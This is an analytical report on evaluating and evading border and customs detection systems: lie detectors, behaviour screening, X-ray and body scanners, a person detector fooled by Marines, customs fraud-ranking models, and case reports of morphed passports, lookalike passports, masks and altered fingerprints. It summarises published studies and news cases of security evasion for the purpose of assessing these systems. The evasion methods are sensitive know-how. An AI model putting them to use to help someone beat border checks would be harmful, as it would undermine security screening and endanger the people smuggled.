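Countermeasures can also defeat tests that record brain activity. Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues (2003), in *Simple, Effective Countermeasures to P300-based Tests of Detection of Concealed Information*, studied a test based on a brain wave that appears when someone recognises a meaningful item. It detected 82 percent of guilty participants who used no countermeasures but only 18 percent of those who did. In 2008 a team led by Rosenfeld introduced a version that easily detected these countermeasures, but two studies in 2011 substantially reduced its accuracy with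 slightly modified countermeasures. The inventor of the concealed information test claimed in 1960 that it resisted faking, but later experiments proved him wrong.

Defences against adversarial examples have a similar history. It is therefore encouraging that the pupil signal withstood countermeasures in one experiment, but the result covers only the techniques these students learned.

### A suppressed signal and an undiagnostic one

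Lie detection can fail because liars learn to suppress a real signal. It can also fail without any countermeasure by the smuggler, because honest people show the supposed signal about as often as liars do.

An experiment with staged lies cannot show which of these failures to expect. Suppose a system detects tension. In the laboratory, volunteers who lie are tense because they have something to hide, while those who tell the truth are relaxed because nothing depends on the result. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen when the same system is used at a border. The last column assumes half the people are lying.

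| Situation | Liars who look tense | Honest people who look tense | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Border, where liars have learned to stay calm | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Border, where honest travellers are tense too | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The laboratory result is the same in either case, and at the border the system does no better than chance. Honest travellers may be tense because they are afraid of the police, of missing a connection or of being refused entry, or because they are answering in a foreign language.

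Two additional groups of participants could separate these explanations. Liars who have practised countermeasures would show whether people can suppress the signal, and honest people under realistic pressure would show whether the signal distinguishes lying from stress. Twyman, Schuetzler and colleagues included the practised liars but not the pressured honest people, although comparing each person with their own baseline gives some protection against mistaking general nervousness for deception. O'Shea and colleagues included neither group. They varied the emotional intensity for liars, some of whom carried a supposed biological weapon, but everyone who told the truth had an ordinary suitcase. Liars also had to remember a false identity, so the network may have detected the effort of remembering, which an honest traveller with a complicated itinerary might also show.

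Additional sensors can make it harder for liars to suppress their reactions, because they have more of them to control. Sensors help much less when those reactions do not distinguish liars from honest travellers, since a racing heart, a tense voice and a stiff posture may all come from the same fear of being refused entry. Current AI models that process video, sound and words together can probably measure such signs more precisely than the small network of 2018. But if developers train and test them on staged lies, a high score will not show how they would classify a frightened honest traveller.

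### The American behaviour-detection programme

The largest attempt to use such signs relied on people. In 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began deploying officers trained to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear and deception. By 2012 the programme, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. Officers typically observed a passenger for less than 30 seconds and gave points for each sign they saw. Passengers with enough points were questioned and searched, and those who reached a second threshold were referred to the police.

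In *Aviation Security* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies. It found that people who judge by behaviour identify deception correctly about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One of the four found that training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. Another found that liars tend to move less, although most people expect them to move more.

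The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, hired a contractor in 2007 to test the programme. The resulting study, published in 2011, reported that 14 of 41 signs were more common among high-risk passengers, defined as those who had false documents or seriously prohibited items, or whom the police arrested. When GAO reanalysed the data with a larger sample, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. Officers who gave points for any of those 20 would, on average, have directed searches towards the wrong people. GAO considered the records too unreliable to settle whether the signs worked.

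The department's study also compared SPOT with random selection and found that SPOT identified more high-risk passengers. But the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, so they may have searched those passengers less carefully. Profiling could also produce such a result. In a small study of a similar programme in another country, passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than randomly selected ones. The difference disappeared when researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes, and the researchers attributed the original difference mainly to profiling.

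GAO also examined the outcomes of about 61,000 referrals at 49 airports in 2011 and 2012. Officers passed about 8,700 of these passengers to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 percent of everyone referred. The recorded reasons for arrest included false documents, drugs and outstanding warrants. The arrest rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many arrests the same number of random searches would have produced.

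GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding. The department disagreed, arguing that laboratory studies do not reproduce an airport, that unpublished research supported its methods, and that GAO had left out research on what people say. GAO replied that its evidence included police interviews with murder suspects, that it had read the additional studies, and that officers talked to passengers at length only after selecting them.

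The TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved the officers to ordinary screening, according to GAO. The TSA had cut its list of signs to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) concluded that 28 of the 36 still lacked valid evidence. These audits did not examine countermeasures, but a smuggler has little need for them if the signs do not distinguish him from an honest passenger.

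### The case for using the tools to refer people

Defenders of these tools reply that the tools can be useful without deciding who is lying. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that SPOT officers looked for fear and stress to select people for closer screening, not to identify liars. iBorderCtrl aimed to support border guards' decisions, and its developers hoped to reduce workload and subjective errors, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation. If officers' own impressions are right 54 percent of the time, even a mediocre tool could do better.

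Suppose that 10 of 10,000 travellers are smuggling and that iBorderCtrl flags travellers at its laboratory rates, catching 74 percent of smugglers and wrongly flagging 24 percent of honest travellers. It would flag about 7 smugglers and 2,400 honest people. At 13 minutes each, the average for a SPOT referral, checking them all would take more than 500 hours. If officers had time for only 100 searches and chose at random among the flagged travellers, they would find 0.3 smugglers on average, compared with 0.1 if they chose among all travellers. Tripling the yield of searches would be useful, even though officers would still miss nearly all the smugglers.

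This argument holds only if smugglers are three times as likely to be flagged at the border, which the laboratory experiment cannot establish. If honest travellers show the same signs just as often, searching flagged travellers will find no more smugglers than searching the same number at random, and it will find fewer if smugglers learn to suppress the signs while honest travellers still show them.

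A referral may also influence the officer who receives it. In the face-matching experiments described earlier, a computer's label changed what people were willing to accept as a match. Similarly, an officer told that a traveller is probably lying may interpret ordinary nervousness as confirmation.

In the interview that follows, an officer can use better evidence than the traveller's manner. GAO cites studies from 2012 and 2013 in which certain ways of questioning, such as asking questions a liar would not have prepared for, helped to identify deceptive people. The officer can also check the answers against tickets, documents and luggage.

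## Experiments on scanners, surveillance cameras and cargo-risk models

Customs officers use paperwork and X-ray images to decide which shipping containers to open, because there is no traveller to question. The software that helps them decide is trained mainly on contraband and fraud that officers have already found, which gives evaders a reason to try methods that officers have not yet discovered.

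### How software finds an object in an image

An X-ray image is a kind of shadow. If the beam starts with intensity I₀ and passes through objects of thickness x₁, x₂ and so on, the intensity that reaches the sensor is

I = I₀ × e^(−μ₁x₁ − μ₂x₂ − …)

where each μ measures how strongly a material absorbs the beam. If one object lets half the beam through and another lets 40 percent through, the spot where they overlap receives 20 percent. That number alone does not reveal that there are two objects. Many scanners therefore use beams of two energies, which materials absorb in different proportions, and colour the image by the estimated type of material. The image still lacks the surface detail of an ordinary photograph, and a packed bag is full of overlaps.

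To train a detector, people draw a box around each forbidden item in thousands of images, and a neural network learns to draw similar boxes. The network gives each box a label, such as "knife", and a confidence score. The operator sees only the boxes that score above a threshold.

Testers compare each of the network's boxes with the human one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If both are squares 10 units wide and one is 2 units to the left of the other, they share 80 square units out of 120, which gives 0.67. Many tests count a box as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more items but produces more false boxes, so researchers usually report the mean average precision (mAP), which averages the share of correct boxes over all thresholds and then over all types of item, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

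Software that looks for people in a camera feed works in much the same way, except that it learns from ordinary or thermal video.

### Objects designed to mislead an X-ray detector

The computer-designed spectacles and make-up described earlier changed the camera image. Most surface colour does not show up in an X-ray scan, so an attacker would need an object that changes the X-ray shadow. *X-Adv* (2023), presented as the first step in studying physical attacks on X-ray detection of prohibited items, showed that a computer can design such objects and that people can make them.

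Researchers built a collection of X-ray images for testing, trained a published detector on one part and tested it on another. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell by as much as 60 percent, though the average fall was presumably smaller. This figure doesn't measure the share of forbidden items that would get through, because mAP covers every threshold and a working scanner uses only one.

A smuggler would also probably not know which detector the scanner used, and the contents of the bag could shift before it was scanned. The object would appear on the operator's screen too, where an odd shape might attract attention even if the software drew no box. But an operator who has learned to rely on the boxes may look less carefully at a bag without one, as people did with faces that software had labelled a match. *X-Adv* covered only some types of prohibited item, and its results may not apply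 to shipping containers, which are much larger and hold different goods.

### A body scanner tested by outsiders

Test results also depend on who does the test and how much time they have with the machine. *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues, 2014) examined an X-ray machine that American airports used between 2009 and 2013 to look for objects under passengers' clothes. According to the team's RadSec summary, which has the same title, nobody independent of the manufacturers and their government customers had ever tested such scanners rigorously.

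The Chaos Computer Club's *Security Analysis of a Full-Body X-Ray Scanner* announces a conference talk by researchers who bought a government-surplus machine and tested it extensively in their laboratory. They were able to hide guns, knives and imitation explosives from the operator. They also altered the machine's software to show the operator an "all-clear" image even when the scanner had detected contraband, according to Patringenaru (2014), *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners*. This resembles an injection attack on a face recognition system, which also requires access to the equipment.

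Mowery and colleagues concluded that the scanner gave weak protection against attackers who adapt to it. Officials who tested it earlier may have found the same weaknesses and kept them secret. But a test that uses a fixed list of hidden objects would probably miss them, because the team found its methods by trying something, looking at the image and trying again. Airport passengers never see the image, but anyone who owns the machine can, so an agency that sells old scanners while similar ones are still in use makes the ones in use easier to defeat.

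The results provide little evidence about current body scanners, which use different technology, and a human operator rather than software judged the images. They are more useful as an example of the open-ended testing suggested earlier for mask and injection detectors.

### Eight Marines and a person detector

The best-known story about fooling a person detector comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), as retold in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to warn infantry squads when people approached. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged them to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected.

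Eight Marines tried to evade a detection system, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a small fir tree in front of him. A human guard would have noticed all five, but the software had been trained to recognise people from examples of people walking. Scharre calls this distributional shift, which means that a system is given data unlike its training data. The Marines had also spent six days with the system, so they had a good idea of what its training data contained.

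The story is an anecdote that one DARPA official, Phil Root, told from memory. Task & Purpose gives no date for the test. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes a field test of the same programme with Marines in California, but that may have been a different event. Even if the eight attempts had been independent, a detector that caught 31 percent of such attempts would miss all eight about one time in 20. The account also doesn't mention how many ordinary walkers the system detected that day, and a broken system would also have missed all eight attempts.

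Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. Developers can now start from models trained on far larger and more varied sets of images, which presumably include people crawling and carrying things. The tests would still have to include people who are trying to hide. An agency that wants to monitor a fence with cameras could hire people to do what the Marines did, add the recordings to the training data, and then have a different group try to avoid detection.

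### How a model ranks customs declarations

Cargo-risk models learn from past declarations, and the most thorough published tests of them concern tax fraud. In *DATE*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) developed a model with the World Customs Organization and Nigeria's customs service. It looks for importers who declare too low a value, the wrong type of goods or a false country of origin. For example, an importer might declare a television, which carries an 8 percent duty, as a duty-free computer monitor. The model does not cover goods smuggled in without a declaration.

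DATE starts with 100 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about a declaration's details. A path through a tree gives a combination of conditions, such as "weighs over 100 kg and contains more than five items". The model turns each combination i into a vector sᵢ and calculates their weighted average:

e = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₁₀₀s₁₀₀

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the importer and the type of goods, because a low price per kilogram may be suspicious for one product and normal for another. The model uses this weighted average and two more vectors, for the importer and the goods, to predict the probability of fraud and the extra tax that an inspection would bring in. Customs can rank declarations by either number and inspect the highest-ranked first. The weights also show which conditions mattered most, so an officer gets a reason for each inspection. In one example,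 the model flagged a used car worth nearly $17,000 whose tax was a tiny fraction of its value.

Kim and colleagues had 1.93 million Nigerian declarations from 2013 to 2017. Nigeria inspected nearly all imports, so the records identified fraud even in declarations that had not looked suspicious. They trained the model on the earlier years and tested it on 276,000 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24 percent were fraudulent. The table shows what customs would have found by inspecting 1 percent of the test declarations.

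| Which declarations customs inspects first | Inspections that find fraud | Share of all recoverable tax |
|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Importers with the worst records | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Highest score from decision trees alone | 90.0% | 24.6% |
| Highest fraud probability from DATE | 92.7% | 45.0% |
| Highest expected revenue from DATE | 82.3% | 49.3% |

Random inspections would have found fraud about 2 percent of the time. DATE did far better than either simple rule, but most of the gain in finding fraud came from its decision trees, an established method. The newer parts of the model mainly helped it find the frauds worth the most. The often-quoted results of 92.7 percent precision and 49.3 percent of revenue come from different rankings. At a 10 percent inspection rate, ranking declarations by fraud probability found 90 percent of the frauds.

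A fault in the data makes these results less certain. For fraudulent imports, the researchers received the values that officers had entered after correcting the declaration, not the false values the importer had declared. The model may therefore have learned to recognise traces of the correction, which a new declaration would not contain. To check, they reduced the values of the fraudulent imports by about 40 percent and repeated the test. At a 1 percent inspection rate, the model did about as well as before. At 5 percent, the recovered revenue fell from 84 to about 77 percent. This is a partial check at best, because multiplying values and taxes by the same number leaves the ratio between them unchanged, and DATE uses that ratio.

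The model was weaker on importers that appeared more than 250 times in the training data. When customs inspected the top 5 percent of declarations within each group, it found 74 percent of frauds by these frequent importers and 90 percent of frauds by new ones. Frequent importers cheat less often, so their frauds are harder to pick out. Kim and colleagues suggest that some fraudsters take new identities to escape a bad record, but these results suggest that they could do better by using the name of an established firm.

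### Only inspected shipments produce labels

Few countries could repeat the Nigerian test, because most inspect only a small share of imports. Kim and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that customs offices in rich countries can inspect at most 5 percent. Those offices never learn whether the uninspected imports contained fraud, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. The problem becomes worse when a model selects the inspections, because its selections also determine its future training data.

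Suppose customs can inspect 500 of 10,000 declarations a week. Past data suggest that fraud affects 10 percent of the 2,000 declarations from one group of importers, group A, and 2 percent of the 8,000 from all other importers, group B. The model selects all 500 declarations from group A, and inspectors find 50 frauds. Fraud in group B then rises to 15 percent. Because the model still selects only from group A, inspectors still find 50 frauds a week and the model appears to work as well as before, while 1,200 frauds a week in group B go undetected.

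If customs had chosen 50 of the 500 inspections at random, about 40 would have been in group B. Those 40 would have found about six frauds in a week instead of the usual one or none, and the retrained model would soon have selected more of group B for inspection. As long as fraud patterns stay the same, choosing those 50 at random finds about three fewer frauds a week, because 50 random inspections find about two frauds and 50 inspections of group A find five.

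Seizure records have the same weakness when developers use them to train X-ray detectors. Most of the contraband in the images comes from loads that officers caught, so the most effective concealment methods are the least likely to appear.

### Decay and random inspection

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* after piloting DATE in a live setting and finding that its performance could be ruined by concept drift, in which the patterns a model has learned stop being true. In one country's records, for instance, two countries supplied most of a certain product in 2015, but a third had replaced them within a few years.

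The researchers used several years of records from three African countries that inspected almost all imports, and simulated what would have happened with fewer inspections. The simulated system started with one month of data and inspected every import, then cut inspections by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10 percent. It retrained the model every week, but only on declarations it had selected for inspection. One version used all its inspections on the declarations that DATE ranked as most suspicious. Another used 90 percent on those and chose the rest at random. The table shows how much extra tax each version recovered near the end of the simulation, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

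| Country | DATE alone | 90% DATE, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M (420,000 imports) | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N (1.93 million imports) | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T (4.17 million imports) | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, DATE alone ended up little better than random selection, which recovered about 11 percent. Random inspections made little difference in the other two countries, but did no harm. In a one-year test on artificial data, DATE alone did slightly better than the mixture, with 30.3 percent against 29.1 percent. The researchers also tried three more complex ways of choosing the last 10 percent, which favoured declarations for which the model's predictions were uncertain. These reached at most 58 percent in country T, so Kim and colleagues advise customs services to start with a simple method.

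In country T, DATE alone concentrated on too few importers. Over five years, it selected about 411,000 imports for inspection from just 1,392 importers. Combining DATE with exploratory inspections took the same number of inspections but covered several times as many importers, found more than twice as many frauds and recovered about three times as much tax. The exploratory inspections found fraud only about 6 percent of the time, below the country's average of 8 percent, but they helped the model find fraud elsewhere. One importer had made 59 declarations, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected. An exploratory inspection then caught him, and the updated model flagged several of his later frauds.

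The World Customs Organization (2023) advertises that DATE performs better than other machine learning models for countries with little training data or low inspection rates. Even if that is true, its performance can still decline over time. The failure in country T may also be partly due to the short period of data the model started with. In the Nigerian test, DATE improved rapidly until it had about two years of data, so an agency with many years of records might keep it working for longer.

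The best share of exploratory inspections varies between countries. At one point in the simulation, it was 1 percent in country M and 30 percent in country T. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a method that adjusts the share over time, according to the model's performance and how much trade has changed. *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection* (Park, Kim and Cha, 2022) describes a system that lets countries share patterns of fraud without revealing their trade records. In tests on more than 8 million declarations, it made fraud detection up to 2 to 11 times better for the countries taking part. Countries could not use it to share patterns of a fraud that is new everywhere, because none of them would have records of it.

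None of these simulations included importers who reacted to the model. The records came from years earlier, when importers were used to almost every shipment being inspected. The results therefore show how a model performs under ordinary changes in trade. Fraudsters who noticed that customs had stopped inspecting certain goods would presumably switch to those goods, and the performance of DATE alone would then decline faster. Random inspection would be more useful in that case, since it also gives every category of goods some chance of being searched, as the game theory described earlier implies.

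### Displacement and technical evasion

When smugglers do react, it can be hard to tell how. Suppose 100 loads of drugs pass through a port each month and customs finds 30 of them. The port installs new scanning software, and a year later customs finds only 15 a month. The smugglers may have learned to hide drugs from the scanner (technical evasion), moved half their loads to another port (displacement), or stopped sending that half altogether. The table shows how an agency could distinguish these explanations.

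| What happened | Loads still arriving | Share found | Random full searches at this port | Seizures at other ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evasion | 100 | 15% | Find drugs as often as before | Unchanged |
| Displacement | 50 | 30% | Find drugs half as often | Rise |
| Smugglers gave up | 50 | 30% | Find drugs half as often | Unchanged |

Technical evasion means the software needs to improve. Displacement can mean that the software deters smugglers, and the answer may be to install it elsewhere. A change of concealment method at the same port could be either. If smugglers stop hiding drugs among goods that are easy to scan through and use a method the scanner detects poorly, they are evading it technically. If they hand the drugs over at sea or bribe a port worker to remove them before the scan, they have avoided the scan without exploiting a weakness in the scanner.

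With random searches, customs would take much longer to answer this question for drugs than for tax fraud. At a port that handles 150,000 containers a month, 100 of them with drugs, customs would find an average of one drug load a month by fully searching 1,500 containers (1 percent) at random. A fall to one every two months could easily be chance, and customs would probably need a year or two of searches to be sure the fall was real. At the 4 percent fraud rate in the Nigerian data, the same 1,500 searches would find about 60 frauds a month, and customs would notice a fall by half almost at once.

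## Case reports of evasion at borders

For travellers, most of the public evidence comes from individual cases that police, courts, researchers and journalists have described. A case can prove that somebody tried a method, and sometimes that it worked once, but it rarely shows how many other people tried it. Random searches could show how often evaders use a method and how often it works.

### Altered passport photographs

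In 2013 Germany's Federal Police found the first known morph at a border, according to *Facial Morphing*, a white paper by IDEMIA, a company that sells identity documents and face recognition software. A traveller had a British passport in which somebody had covered the owner's printed photograph with a blend of the owner's face and the traveller's, rather than submitting the blend in a fraudulent passport application.

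The forgery covered only the printed page. The chip presumably still held the owner's photograph, so an automated gate would have compared the traveller's face with the owner's. The blended photograph on the page makes more sense as a way to fool an officer, who might compare it with the traveller and then with the chip photograph on a screen, and see some resemblance both times. IDEMIA does not explain what made the police suspicious.

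In the next well-known case, in September 2018, German activists obtained a genuine German passport from a passport office using a photograph that blended the face of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, with that of a member of their group. Christoph Busch (2023) uses the case in his lecture slides, *Morphing Attack Detection - State of the Art and Challenges*, to show that the problem is real. The activists publicised it themselves, and there is little doubt that the office issued the passport. But they were making a political point and nobody expected Mogherini to travel on the passport, so they tested only the application stage, and only once.

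Criminal cases are harder to document. IDEMIA, which sells protection against morphing, writes that at least four European countries later reported genuine passports with morphed photos, all of which officials found by chance. It concludes that these are very likely a tiny part of an enormous problem. The chance discoveries do suggest that officials missed other morphs, but they don't show how many.

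The largest documented group of cases comes from Slovenia. According to Busch's slides, Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that officers at Ljubljana airport had detected more than 40 morphing cases in the previous 12 months. Albanian citizens were buying the passports through a professional service that included a travel route to Canada. The slides describe the Albanians as the applicants, but Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, which draws on an interview with Busch, describes a Slovenian owner who shares the passport with an Albanian traveller. The second version is more plausible because a passport office would normally expect the applicant to be a citizen.

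These morphs had to pass a check at the passport office and then at each border on the route. The airport police found them, so the passport office had presumably accepted the photographs. Neither account explains whether an officer, a gate or a tip exposed them. Forty cases in a year at one airport could mean that the trade was concentrated there, or that the police had found a few and learned what to look for.

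### More than 1,000 morphs, or a few dozen

Busch's slides also mention more than 1,000 reported cases of passports with morphs, without giving a source. Science Norway gives the same number for cases discovered by border inspectors around Europe, and adds that nobody knows how many people got through. Both figures come from Busch, so they should probably count as one source. He is a professor in Norway and a co-founder of the European Association for Biometrics, so he may well have seen unpublished police figures. But outsiders cannot check the total, the period it covers or what counted as a case.

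A survey by iMARS, an EU-funded research project on manipulated passport photographs, found far fewer morphs. The project asked 20 agencies in 19 countries, including passport offices, border authorities, police forces and ministries. According to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, about half had never discovered a morph, and the others had found between one and five each. That puts the total at roughly 10 to 50. Some agencies had recorded more than 100 cases of other kinds of image manipulation, so a general failure to keep records does not explain the low numbers.

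Both figures can be right if the cases are concentrated in a few places. If 1,000 cases were spread evenly over 30 countries, each would have about 33, and at least one agency in a survey of 19 countries would almost certainly have reported more than five. But five agencies that each found 40 morphs a year would reach 1,000 in five years, and a survey that missed those five could record very few. The police at Ljubljana airport found at least eight times as many morphs in one year as any agency in the survey reported. The police may not have taken part, or may have counted differently. The questionnaire was also still open when iMARS presented these results.

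An agency that has found no morphs may lack a good way to find them. People rather than software found most of the morphs reported in the survey, and people are unreliable at this task. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate told the iMARS workshop that morphs are much harder for both people and algorithms to detect when a passport is nearly ten years old, because the holder has aged.

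A simple formula shows why a count of cases cannot give a success rate. If n people use a method and officials detect each of them with probability d, the expected number of recorded cases is

k = n × d

Forty recorded cases could mean that 50 people tried the method and 80 percent were caught, so 10 got through. They could also mean that 4,000 people tried it and 1 percent were caught, so 3,960 got through. An agency needs a separate estimate of the number of attempts or the detection rate to tell these apart.

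Case counts also distort comparisons between methods. Suppose 1,000 people travel on crude forgeries, which officers catch half the time, and another 1,000 travel on morphs, which officers catch 2 percent of the time. The records will contain 500 forgeries and 20 morphs, so forgeries will appear 25 times as common even though equal numbers of people used each. An agency that set its priorities by these records would neglect the more successful method.

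### Borrowed passports

An impostor who looks enough like a passport's owner can use the passport unaltered. In October 2025 Chelmsford Crown Court in England sentenced two members of a gang that had brought asylum seekers to Britain for money. During 2019 and 2020 gang members flew to a European city, gave an asylum seeker a false passport and escorted them on a flight back, according to 5KBW's *two sentenced for evading immigration controls* (2025), a notice from the prosecuting barrister's chambers. Griffiths (2025), in *People-smugglers used 'look-alike' passports to sneak migrants into Britain*, appears to describe the same case. He reports that the gang used stolen passports whose photographs resembled the migrants and charged about £8,000 a person for the journey from France.

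The passengers claimed asylum when they reached British passport control. The passport therefore only had to deceive whoever checked it before the flight, and a better gate in Britain would have made no difference. The evidence is unusually strong because prosecutors had to prove the case at a ten-day trial, using flight records, phone messages, location data and security-camera footage. But a conviction doesn't show how many of the defendants' clients airline staff turned away.

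Records of asylum cases should include more successful evasions than records of other cases, because asylum seekers soon come forward and officials can then ask how they travelled. A wanted man who crosses a border on a borrowed passport stays silent about it. Officials may still not have the asylum seeker's passport, since the traveller may have destroyed it.

Television journalists have also staged attempts. For the Channel 4 series *Smuggled*, British citizens tried to re-enter the UK undetected. One man returned from the Netherlands on a friend's passport, sitting in the back seat of a car. The officials did not notice, although they had access to high-quality images to help them catch impostors, according to ITV News' *Smuggled* (2019). All four groups in the first episode got in, most of them without a borrowed passport. One couple, for example, used a camper van.

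The film is good evidence that the man passed a human check, but it shows little about how often others would. A method that works only one time in 20 could still succeed on a crew's single attempt, and a television producer has more reason to broadcast a success than a failure. The participants also reportedly carried their correct documents and travelled with a producer, so they had less reason to look nervous than a real impostor. The Home Office called the broadcast irresponsible because it came weeks after 39 people had died in a lorry trailer and because it gave smugglers publicity. Channel 4 replied that the methods were already well known and that the public needed to know how easily they worked.

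### Masks, bandages, fingerprints and irises

In a well-known case from October 2010, a young man boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver under another person's identity, wearing a silicone mask that made him look elderly. He took the mask off during the flight and asked for asylum in Canada. The case became public because CNN obtained an internal alert from the Canadian border agency.

The mask had to fool the staff who checked him before boarding, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that software compared his face with a photograph. The case is therefore evidence that people can miss a good mask, but not that a modern gate with good mask detection would.

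Turkish police described a simpler disguise from the period when face masks were compulsory. A gang had given a traveller a false passport and bandaged his head to make him look like a patient who had just had surgery. The authorities said the disguise was meant to prevent facial recognition, according to Daily Sabah. The traveller first had to get past passport officers, and a gang member went with him and told them the traveller could not speak. The disguise failed because the police became suspicious, according to Duvar English's *Istanbul Airport police foil attempt to smuggle migrant*.

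Bandages hide a face from a camera, but they also attract attention at a supervised check. The invented surgery gave the officers a reason not to look underneath or ask questions. Police believe the gang had used this pretext before, which suggests that it sometimes worked. They base this on their investigation and suspects' testimony, and neither newspaper reports how many earlier journeys there were.

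A fingerprint case from Japan is more relevant to automated checks. Japan compares foreign visitors' fingerprints with stored records, which include those of people it has deported. In December 2009, BBC News reported that a Chinese woman deported from Japan had re-entered the country after surgery to alter her fingerprints. The border system had failed to recognise her, and police noticed the scars only after arresting her on suspicion of a sham marriage. The case is a rare documented example of someone hiding their identity from a one-to-many search in operational use.

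In *Altered Fingerprints* (2012), Yoon, Feng and Jain collected several such cases and studied 4,433 altered fingerprints from 270 people, which a law-enforcement agency had supplied. They found that alteration can stop a commercial program from matching a print to an earlier one from the same finger. Software that measures print quality does not always flag altered prints, because they can still be clear. They therefore designed a detector that looks for unnatural patterns in ridge direction and in the points where ridges end or divide.

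Like other case records, the collection is biased because it contains only alterations that somebody recognised. It probably includes too many crude ones, so a detector that performs well on it may do worse on alterations that nobody has noticed. Manual work, burns and skin disease also damage fingertips, so scars alone do not prove an attempt at concealment.

The United Arab Emirates has faced a similar problem with iris recognition, which it uses to check whether arriving foreigners have previously been expelled. *Iris recognition and the challenge of homeland and border control security in UAE* (Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri, 2008) reports that some expelled people tried to return by temporarily changing how their eyes looked to the scanner. The authorities discovered this and added a check for it. This account comes from insiders, and independent evidence of how many people got through before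 the check was added is lacking.

Both systems searched a list of people who should not be in the country, so an evader only had to avoid a match. If such a system treats an unusual finger or eye as an ordinary non-match, people have a reason to alter theirs. An agency can remove much of the advantage of doing so by referring anyone with an unusual or unreadable print or iris to an officer, but this delays some honest travellers with injuries or eye conditions.

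### Surgery to match a passport

On 30 November 2026, Channel 4's investigative series *Dispatches* broadcast *Undercover: Britain's People Smugglers*. The programme alleges that smugglers send clients for cosmetic procedures to make them look more like the owner of a genuine passport. In a later social media post, *Dispatches* said its undercover journalists had met a man who claimed to be a doctor and who, for $18,000, helped people match someone else's passport photograph. Gooya News' *پیشنهادی شوکه‌کننده در یک کلینیک ایرانی در استانبول* (2026), a Persian-language report, reproduces the post.

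The journalists showed the man a picture of a team member beside someone else's passport photograph and said they wanted to use the passport to travel to Britain. He compared the two faces and proposed treatment. IBTimes UK's *Migrants Offered Cosmetic Surgery To Match Genuine Passports in UK People-Smuggling Scheme* reports that he also admitted he could not guarantee the reporter would pass security checks. A second practitioner offered fewer treatments for about £330.

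The man who quoted $18,000 denies facilitating illegal immigration or arranging cosmetic procedures for that purpose. His lawyers describe him as a medical tourism consultant, Gooya News reports. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea, in *Μετανάστες*, writes that he asked a journalist to delete messages and passport photographs from his phone because he knew the activity was illegal. A practitioner's lawyer said such remarks were general advice about privacy, according to Newsit's *Μπότοξ, εμφυτεύματα και πλαστικές για διαβατήριο άλλου*. Even if the journalists have interpreted the footage correctly, it documents an offer and cannot show how a treated face would score at a gate.

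The smugglers made much larger claims, saying that thousands of people had used the method, that face recognition software had found similarities of 90 to 95 percent after treatment, and that they could search hundreds of thousands of passports for a suitable face. Smugglers have a strong incentive to exaggerate when they are trying to sell a journey. As explained earlier, a similarity percentage from unknown software is also weak evidence of how a border gate would respond.

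The claim about passports is technically plausible, since a large pool makes close matches much easier to find. IDEMIA had already warned that fraudsters could use face recognition to pick the best lookalike from a stock of lost or stolen documents. But a smuggler with hundreds of thousands of passports should seldom need to alter a client's face. The client whose story prompted the investigation, an Iranian woman who reached Britain in 2022, travelled on the passport of a woman 25 years older. Either her smuggler did not have a huge choice of passports or he chose badly.

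Yasminara Khan, one of the journalists, said that the practice goes back about ten years and that some doctors see more than 100 such clients a month, according to Newsbomb's *«Πρέπει να αλλάξεις πρόσωπο»*. Tony Smith, a former head of the UK Border Force, said that he had never heard of cosmetic surgery for this purpose. This is limited evidence that the practice is rare, because he left the Border Force in 2013, before the period Khan describes, and because officers might not recognise the treatment. He called for an urgent investigation by the National Crime Agency, which said that it had about 100 investigations into organised immigration crime under way.

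The Home Office replied that lookalike passports are a known form of fraud, and that officers use intelligence, document checks and biometric checks to find impostors before travel and at the border. It added that a person who resembles a passport photograph will not necessarily pass a biometric check. This is correct, and the surgery experiments described earlier give it some support. But Ta Nea reports that smugglers tell clients to destroy the passport after they arrive and claim asylum. Such a client never has to match the photograph at a British gate, so the important check takes place before departure. An expert in forensic face identification said that smugglers look for points where identification depends on human judgement alone.

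The people who have the procedures bear most of the risk. The Iranian woman had injections that made her look older, and later paid the same smugglers to bring her 18-year-old daughter. When the mother doubted that her daughter looked enough like the passport photograph, the smuggler said he would fix the girl's face. Newsbomb reports that the procedures disfigured the daughter, while Ta Nea writes only that they noticeably changed her appearance. Both women reached Britain.

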